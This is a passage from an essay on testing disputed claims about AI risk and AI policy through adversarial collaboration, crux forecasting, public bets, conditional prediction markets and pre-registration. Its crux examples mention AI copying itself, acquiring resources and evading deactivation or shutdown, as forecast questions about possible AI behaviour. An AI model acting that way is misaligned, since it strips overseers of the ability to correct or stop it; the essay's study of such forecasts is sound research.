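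The percentages describe guests on one podcast, and lobbyists or legislators may argue differently. The analysis may also have missed some moral disagreements, because 42.5% of the premises about values were unstated and had to be inferred by the language models, compared with 9% of those about facts. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, which is better evidence for the accuracy of the extraction than for the classification of disagreements.

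In the LessWrong debate about Tabarrok's essay, a dispute that had seemed to be about whose lives count became mainly a dispute about what researchers would achieve in an extra year. Matthew Barnett, who cares a great deal about people alive today, worried that more people would die if AI were delayed. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he reasoned that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of doom by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is a demanding standard, because it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all those deaths. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who mostly care about the present generation, and estimated that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett thought an improvement that large was unlikely, because he put the whole risk at not much more than 10%. He found it plausible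 that a pause could reduce the risk by more than 0.7 points, but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

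## Adversarial collaboration between opponents

Barnett and Kokotajlo identified the estimate they disagreed about, but they had no agreed way to test it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes it as a technique for resolving scientific conflicts. Psychologists developed it for academic disputes, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried it on the question of whether AI will destroy humanity.

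### Kahneman's method

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces his interest in the method to a disagreement with his wife and colleague, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and they would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory and he lost.

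People seem to become cleverer when they have to explain away a result, which Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, they struggle to think of the extra assumption that would reconcile their theory with a surprising outcome. Once they know the outcome, they can work backwards from it. They then sincerely believe that their only mistake was to accept the test as fair.

He drew up his first protocol for the method during a dispute with two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, about what people regret. He and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig later published a revised version, after a tense collaboration in which Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. The method has six main steps:

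1. Recruit people who really hold the opposing views.
2. Agree on a statement of the dispute that describes each position fairly.
3. Design a test that both sides accept.
4. Write down what each side predicts, and which results would change its mind.
5. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust, to keep the records and settle arguments about what people predicted.
6. Publish the results jointly, including any disagreement that remains.

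Kahneman's protocol also asks both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side can then propose another experiment, so the losers can test their new objections. Kahneman told Big Think that opponents can write up the results "in two voices" if they still interpret them differently, and that they have to be willing to accept a draw.

Some recent projects give the opponents less control. The Templeton Foundation is spending $20 million on five collaborations between rival theories of consciousness. Neutral laboratories collect the data, and the theorists sign a commitment to take unwelcome results seriously, though Kahneman predicted that they would break it. He also recommended combining adversarial collaboration with preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data.

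He did not expect the method to change many minds. He thought its main benefit was better experiments. Researchers tend to choose tests that are likely to support them, without noticing, while an opponent pushes for tests that might prove them wrong. In all three of his own experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that turned out to be wrong. Onlookers can then see which researcher needs more and more excuses to defend a theory, even if that researcher doesn't see it.

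Kahneman thought ordinary academic controversy was a waste of effort. The psychologist Lee Jussim strongly disagrees in *Adversarial Collaborations*. Jussim has a point, because anyone can publish a criticism without the other side's consent, which a collaboration requires.

### The study of AI risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) estimated risks to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly engaged with the arguments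 about AI.

The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They debated on a forum, questioned outside experts and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative.

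The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Apart from the first row, the figures are group medians:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI |
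| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
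| AI causes at least one of several terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' views barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, while five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The discussions may not have caused these changes. Three of the six concerned participants cited the response of governments and the public, since GPT-4 had just come out and politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously.

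Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, the answers mostly matched. However, a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how likely it was to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups differed more generally in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent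 species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

Narrowing the disagreement might have been enough for policy purposes. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. People who share that view could support the same law without agreeing on the probability.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the safety community, paid for the study and helped to choose the concerned participants, so there is good reason to check how the institute selected people. But the result was inconvenient for the funder, because researchers whom its own staff had recommended spent two months failing to persuade the sceptics. One commenter thought the failure counted against the concerned group, because its members would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while the superforecasters had little to lose by changing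 their minds. That incentive is a reason to discount the concerned group's confidence, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### How the study measured a crux

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's position. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the best ones into forecasting questions and measured how much each participant could expect to learn from the answer to each.

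Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it does not, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The value of the question to her is the average size of these two changes, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

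value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D measures the distance from her old belief *p* to her new belief *q*. On the logarithmic scale that reproduces the study's figures, it is:

D = q × log₁₀(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

For Alice, D is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00266 if it is no, so the question is worth 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her. The question's answer would therefore give her about 2% of the most she could learn, which is comparable to the concerned group's best cruxes.

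A question scores zero if neither answer would change the person's mind. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data files, Eve thinks there is a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack but would put the risk from AI at 3% whether or not one happened. A question about an alarming event also scores low if the person thinks the event will almost certainly not happen.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast on learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or that the US government had begun to require tests of AI systems before release.

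Each group's best short-term crux was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, halved their estimates of the risk. These revisions by the researchers would lower the median concerned forecast to 6% but leave the median sceptic's forecast unchanged. Two groups that rely on different experts have little reason to converge, even though relying on experts can be sensible.

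The study used a second measure to find questions that would bring opponents closer together. The best was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned, were the typical pair on this question:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
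|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts that the answer would be yes into a probability of about 22%. On that basis, this pair should expect a gap of a little under 22 points in 2030, about 5% smaller than it was.

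Even this small improvement depends on combining their forecasts. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because the two possible changes in her forecast cancel out on average. People who reason consistently cannot expect evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction, because they would have moved it already. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does. A question can therefore be a good crux even though neither side expects the answer to persuade them.

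The wording of such a question matters too. One sceptic, James, warned beforehand that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely", with abilities too weak to be dangerous. Recording that objection in 2023 is better than first hearing it in 2030. OpenAI's hacking accident in 2026 does not settle the question by itself, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities.

The forecasts also cannot show whether a policy would backfire. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they did not. This gap is weaker support for a pause than it appears, because governments that could agree on one would probably be handling AI well in other ways too, and the lower figure partly reflects that. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point in reverse about regulation. Someone might be more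 worried after a law passed, even if the law helped, because only frightening AI would have persuaded legislators to pass it.

Most of the study's questions will not have answers until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has already scored 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. That gives outsiders no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100. Even a clear winner would not have settled the matter, since nobody knows how well short-term accuracy predicts accuracy on events decades away.

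### A dispute that data could narrow

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, others say both sides are equally rigid, and others say the extremes on both sides are more rigid than the centre. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view.

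They first had to agree on what rigidity was. They listed 44 measures that earlier researchers had used, rated them independently and discarded any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

They then tested possible materials on 2,012 people. They chose pairs of political statements that favoured opposite sides, such as that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. They attributed the evidence to sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A colleague who had neither taken sides in the dispute nor helped design the studies analysed the data.

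The two preregistered studies had 6,181 participants after exclusions. People rated the accuracy of a statement from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Average move towards the evidence, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average move towards the evidence, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |

Most people in both studies moved towards the evidence, as participants did in Guess and Coppock's experiments. People with more extreme views moved slightly less. In the combined data, people whose views were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less, depending on how the researchers measured extremism.

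All the opponents accepted these figures. They concluded that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group was especially rigid, it was the right, particularly the far right. But they also agreed that the differences were too small to be of much practical use, and that researchers should ask in which situations ideology matters instead of who is more rigid.

The opponents acknowledged that the results did not settle which theory had won. Those who believe that conservatives are more rigid can cite a difference in the predicted direction in both studies, while those who believe in symmetry can reply that the difference is close to zero. The opponents had allowed both readings by deciding not to fix in advance how large a difference would count as meaningful. They were right that any cut-off would be arbitrary, but even an arbitrary one would have forced each side to say beforehand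 what it would regard as a defeat.

This collaboration could produce a finding because its participants disagreed about something that happens all the time and takes a few minutes to observe. They could collect thousands of cases and compare liberals with conservatives directly. The participants in the AI study disagreed about whether a single event would happen by 2100, and in two months they could collect only each other's opinions. They worked hard and mostly treated each other well, so more goodwill would probably not have helped.

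Bowes and colleagues had to narrow their question to get a finding. They learned how Americans in 2022 responded to short pieces of evidence about a few political topics, but the original theories about conservative and liberal minds are much broader. Backfire claims about AI need to be narrowed in the same way. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a law, but opponents can often test one step in the causal path from the law to the harm.

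### A possible collaboration on safety rules

The claim that safety rules entrench large AI companies depends partly on whether business customers prefer developers legally required to publish safety plans and undergo audits. Adversarial collaboration would suit this question, and an experiment could help answer it without waiting for years of market data.

The researchers might recruit 2,000 people who buy software for hospitals, banks and other businesses, and ask each to choose between a large AI developer and a cheaper small one. They would divide the buyers at random into three groups. The first would see only the products and prices. The second would also learn that the law requires a safety plan and an audit from the large developer but exempts the small one. The third would learn all this and also see that the small developer had voluntarily published its own safety plan. If the second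 group chose the large developer much more often than the first, the law would be giving it an advantage. The third group's choices would show whether a small developer could cancel that advantage fairly cheaply by publishing a plan.

An adversarial collaboration could pair a researcher from Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, with an economist who shares Andreessen Horowitz's view that the bill entrenches the biggest companies. The arbiter should have no investments in AI and no funding from either camp, and an independent statistician should analyse the choices.

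Before recruiting anyone, the opponents would have to agree that survey choices are a fair guide to real purchases, because otherwise the loser will object afterwards that they are not. They would also need to say how large a shift would matter, since a shift of two percentage points could leave them where Bowes and colleagues ended up. They would have to accept that a negative result would answer only one objection to the law, because compliance costs might still hurt companies just above the exemption. Finally, they would have to decide whether a positive result would count as a backfire, which depends on whether restraining large companies was one of the law's aims.

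A company or an investor has good reasons to refuse an adversarial collaboration. It can tell legislators that a law will crush start-ups while nobody has tested the claim, but if it joined a study that failed to support the claim, its opponents could cite the result for years. A campaign group runs a similar risk if the study supports the industry's claim, and may also fear that taking part would make that claim look respectable. Both have to win votes this year, and a collaboration may take several years. Bowes and colleagues note that the method tends to produce small, qualified results, while science rewards big ones. Politics probably rewards big results even more.

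Opponents who collaborate can also face resistance from their own allies. Kahneman spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, a leading admirer of the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, and both had to overcome objections from their own camps. Two other critics at first declined to collaborate with Kahneman, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. A lobbyist who worked with the other side would also have to explain it to an employer.

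Opponents who refuse to test a claim may doubt it, but they may also have other reasons. When almost no researchers in a troubled field of psychology accepted Kahneman's suggestion that they repeat each other's experiments, he concluded that they lacked real confidence in their results. But a company might refuse because its lawyers routinely reject such proposals, and a small charity because it has no staff to spare. A refusal is stronger evidence of doubt if the test would demand very little of the refuser and the refuser has called its claim obvious.

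Academics who have publicly taken sides would be easier to recruit than companies, though the companies could then disown the result. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) suggests making adversarial collaboration part of scientific peer review, because individual researchers are often reluctant at first. A legislature could similarly offer to pay for a joint study when witnesses make opposite predictions about a bill, and record who declined. A public bet would require less cooperation, since the two sides would only have to agree on how to decide the winner.

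## Public bets and conditional forecasts

Two people who bet on a claim have to agree on exact terms, a date and what the loser pays. Backfire claims usually include none of these. When Collin McCune warned that SB 53 risked entrenching the biggest AI companies, he gave no measure of entrenchment and no year, so no result could clearly prove him wrong.

The odds a bettor accepts show how confident they are. Someone who risks $300 to win $100 should expect to lose money if the chance of winning is below 75%. Bettors who exaggerate their confidence therefore risk losing money, which makes a bet more informative than a claim with no money behind it. But a bet is evidence only of what the bettor believes, which may be wrong.

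### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought that a growing population would use up the planet's resources and push up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep prices down. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials for a bet, and Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

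Many people have treated the result of the Simon-Ehrlich bet as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. Because the periods overlap heavily, they contain little more information than ten separate decades would, so 61.6% is not clearly different from half. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scores each metal separately and finds a roughly even split.

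Ten years was also too short to settle this dispute, because both men were making claims about the long run and prices over a decade depend on recessions, wars and cartels. Our World in Data sides with Simon on better evidence than the bet. Prices have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Long-run results still depend on the end date. According to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon would have won the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

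Suppose Simon had a 60% chance of winning a ten-year bet if his theory were right and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's were. His victory would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise an undecided listener's confidence in his theory from 50% to 60%.

Ehrlich conceded even less. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered to bet on 15 other trends, such as rising temperatures and shrinking cropland per person. Simon, who had predicted that human welfare would improve, refused. He said the offer was like answering a prediction about Olympic performances with a bet on the weather or the state of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the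 15 trends, but he could still have been right about welfare.

A long record of bets is better evidence than a single bet. In 2020 the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had won all 21 of his public bets, and argued that such a record is almost all signal. How much the record shows depends on which bets he accepted. He would win 21 in a row about once in two million tries if each bet were a coin toss, but about once in nine if he bet only when he had a 90% chance of winning.

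### Bets on AI

In April 2022 a forum post estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who later debated the value of a pause with Kokotajlo, thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them. Four were results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

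Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of January 2026, or risk three dollars to win one with a deadline of January 2030. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett also explained why his predictions had been poor. One reason was that the knowledge test was multiple choice, so a model could score 25% by guessing.

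The bet was a less direct test of the post than it seemed. To take it, someone had to think the chance of two milestones was above 50% by 2026 or above 75% by 2030. One commenter pointed out that a person could believe everything in the post and still decline. Barnett thought there was a huge gap between AI doing well on a few tests and AI transforming the economy, so losing the bet did not commit him to the post's conclusion. He complained that designing good bets about AI timelines was "actually really damn hard".

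After reading the offer, the original poster retracted his post, mainly because he thought it had not been constructive. Readers who took Barnett's willingness to bet as evidence that he was right would have been misled.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a larger bet, still open, between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

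Brundage's odds imply he puts the chance of success above 91%. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only some reputation and the choice of charity.

The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI in March 2025, after mocking inflated predictions about it, and lost much sooner than he expected. By August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

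All these bets concern what AI can do. Bets on what a policy will do seem to be much rarer, and there is no prominent one on export controls or state AI laws. Oliver Habryka's offer to bet on how Microsoft would fix Bing came closer to a policy bet, because it concerned one step in a causal argument.

### Which forecasters were too slow

Scoring many forecasts together gives a better idea of who tends to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected, including himself:

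| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
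| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast progress well.

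A listener who had dismissed the leaders' predictions because they profit from optimism would have made a worse mistake than the leaders did.

The scoring covers only one short period, in which AI improved faster than its earlier trend. Results on different tests tend to rise together, so a group that always expects rapid progress would have looked accurate on nearly all of them. Other forecasters did better over 2025 alone. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though the forecasters underestimated progress on another test, Cybench, by 20 percentage points.

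Most forecasters, including those who greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A backfire claim depends on predicting how people and governments will react to a policy, and none of these scores measures that skill.

### Betting on a policy

A bet can have a suitable date and measure and still fail to test a policy. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 for the next two years. Two people could bet on whether a Chinese company will sell a chip that good by the end of 2027. But if one does, the result would not show whether export controls had delayed the chip or sped it up.

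A conditional forecast gets closer to the question by giving the probability of an outcome if a policy is adopted. The forecaster can also give the probability of the same outcome if the policy is not adopted. For a proposed law, traders can produce these two probabilities in a pair of conditional markets. In the first, a contract pays $1 if the law passes and the outcome happens. If the law fails, the organisers cancel all trades and return the money. The second market works the same way, except that trades are cancelled if the law passes. A price of 25 cents in the first market means traders put the chance of the outcome at about 25% if the law passes.

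The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make government decisions, a system he calls futarchy. The blog of the cryptocurrency project Ethereum (2014) gives its slogan as "vote values, but bet beliefs". Citizens would vote on how to measure the country's success, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders expected to improve that measure. In a backfire dispute, voters might choose the number of serious AI accidents as the measure, and traders would bet on that number with and without a proposed safety law.

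### Why the gap can mislead

As with the forecasts about an international pause, the difference between the two prices need not be the policy's effect. Suppose that AI development over the next few years will be either alarming or calm, with equal probability. An alarming period makes an accident more likely, and it also makes legislators more likely to pass the law:

| | Alarming period | Calm period |
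|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious accident without the law | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious accident with the law | 30% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk of an accident whether or not the period is alarming. But if it passes, there is an 80% chance that the period is alarming, so the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If it fails, there is only a 20% chance that the period is alarming, and the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Traders who understood this would set prices of 25 cents and 16 cents. An opponent could then cite the market as proof that the law backfires, although the average risk would be 17.5% if the law always passed and 25% if it never did.

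The blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets share the problems of observational studies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the same blogger, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

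Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices can be biased but thinks organisers can avoid it. He discusses an example of Dynomight's that another blogger, Bolton Bailey, turned into a real experiment. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it is the heads coin. The organisers reveal which kind coin B is a day before the markets close, then flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Before the announcement, traders paid far more for coin B even though coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, because they knew that if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

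### Possible remedies

Hanson says the problem arises when traders set prices and new information then appears that influences the decision. He would announce the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry about later news. In the safety law example, traders who already knew that the period was alarming would set prices of 30 cents with the law and 40 cents without it, correctly showing that the law helps. If the timing is uncertain, the markets can include waiting as a third option.

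This works only if traders know everything relevant that the legislators know. Hanson would therefore let people with inside information trade. That might improve the prices, but a legislator who could both trade and vote would have a financial reason to vote a particular way.

The most reliable remedy is to decide some cases at random. If a lottery decided whether the safety law passed, alarming periods would be equally common with and without the law, and the prices would settle at 17.5 cents and 25 cents. The government could hold a lottery in only one case out of a hundred and cancel all bets in the other 99. Traders could use the same money in many markets at once, since nearly all the bets would be refunded.

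Few legislatures would pass or reject an important law by lottery. Export licences are better suited to random decisions, because officials already decide them case by case and could approve some borderline applications at random. The results would show whether a Chinese company that gets Nvidia chips buys fewer from Huawei, but not whether the whole policy strengthens China's chip industry, since Beijing reacts to the policy rather than to a single licence.

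### Stakes, delays and disputes

A bet discourages insincere predictions only if losing would hurt the speaker. Suppose that a chip company would lose $5 billion in sales under a ban, and that predicting backfire reduces the chance of a ban by one percentage point. The prediction is worth $50 million in expected sales, so the company could lose a $1 million bet on it and still consider the money well spent. The same bet would be a serious risk for an academic or a small charity. A bet made with an executive's own money might be more informative, provided the company did not reimburse any loss.

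Late payouts weaken the incentive too. A person who took Barnett's 2030 offer had to set aside $3,000 for nearly eight years to win $1,000, a return of less than 4% a year even if they were certain to win. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* mentions that one of the bettors in a long bet may also die before it ends. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings paid afterwards, so Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky at the start of their bet, and Yudkowsky must pay back a larger sum if the world survives until 2030. This amounts to a high-interest loan, and a pessimist who could borrow more cheaply from a bank would have no financial reason to accept it.

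Some bettors can also influence the result. A venture investor who bet that SB 53 would reduce funding for start-ups could fund fewer of them. In a conditional market, a company might also move the price to sway the decision. For example, a company opposed to a safety law could buy contracts that pay if the law passes and an accident follows. If the rising price frightens legislators into rejecting the law, the organisers refund the company's money. Other traders can profit by selling at the inflated price, but only if the law still has a chance of passing. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* lists manipulation among the common objections to Hanson's proposal, along with the difficulty of defining the measure that settles the bets.

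Even careful bettors have trouble with definitions. Barnett and Besiroglu specified how many dishes the robot had to handle and how many it could break. In a dispute, they planned to ask the paper or video's lead author whether the robot qualified, though that person would have a reason to say yes. Marcus and Brundage gave a panel of judges broad discretion, then softened the mathematics task after Litt raised concerns about it. A bet on whether SB 53 had entrenched large companies would be harder to settle than either, because the judges would also have to agree on what would have happened without the law.

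## Fixing in advance what would count as backfire

Someone who makes a backfire claim can also commit to a test without finding an opponent to bet against, by publishing a pre-registered indicator. This is a figure to watch, with a threshold and a date, announced before anyone knows the result. They can still move the threshold or switch to a different figure later, but everyone can see the change. Medical researchers have worked this way for more than twenty years, so there is some evidence of what it prevents.

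### The record of pre-registration

Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing a study's main outcome after they have seen the data. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers can present that one as the main outcome, a useless drug will often seem to work.

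Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute had funded:

| | Appeared before 2000 | Appeared in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Used a placebo for comparison | 18 | 16 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
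| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to make that the main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones. This finding is the study's best evidence because it does not depend on comparing the earlier trials with the later ones.

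The fall from 57% to 8% is harder to interpret. Placebos were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not explain it. But approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. Eighteen of the later trials also received their first funding before 2000, so researchers may have registered some of them after the trials began.

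Some psychology journals go further and agree to publish a study before its results are known, a format called a Registered Report. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) found that 44% of 71 Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. The gap narrows only slightly, to 50% against 96%, when direct replications are excluded. Researchers may save this format for hypotheses they doubt, which could explain part of the gap.

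A vague registration achieves much less. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Registration with a detailed analysis plan did seem to reduce it. A lobbyist's promise to "monitor market concentration" has the same weakness as registration alone, because it doesn't specify what change would count as backfire.

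Registration rules also help only if researchers follow them. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% to only 52% between 2005 and 2015. A legal duty seems to work better. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* compared trials of new heart and diabetes drugs before and after a US law made registration compulsory. Before the law, companies published 95% of the trials that government reviewers considered positive and 68% of the rest. Afterwards, they registered every trial and published 97% of the positive ones and all of the rest, though there were only seven of those.

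### A form for backfire claims

Anyone who predicts that a measure will backfire could fill in a form with eight lines:

- Measure: the policy, as written or as enforced.
- Outcome: what will get worse, and how to count it.
- Comparison: a group that the measure does not affect, or a forecast of what would happen without it.
- Threshold: how large the change has to be.
- Date: when to look.
- Data source: who collects the figures.
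- Result against the claim: what would count as a defeat.
- Interests: what the author gains if others believe the claim.

Authors should leave a gap between the threshold for backfire and the result that would count against the claim, so that results in between count as inconclusive. They can check that a threshold is fair by asking whether they would accept it from an opponent, which is the reversal test. Readers can use the line on interests to see which of the author's choices to examine most carefully.

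The thresholds in the three forms below are only illustrative.

### New developers and compliance costs

This form is for a venture investor who claims that state safety laws entrench large AI companies:

| | New developers' share | Compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws | The same laws |
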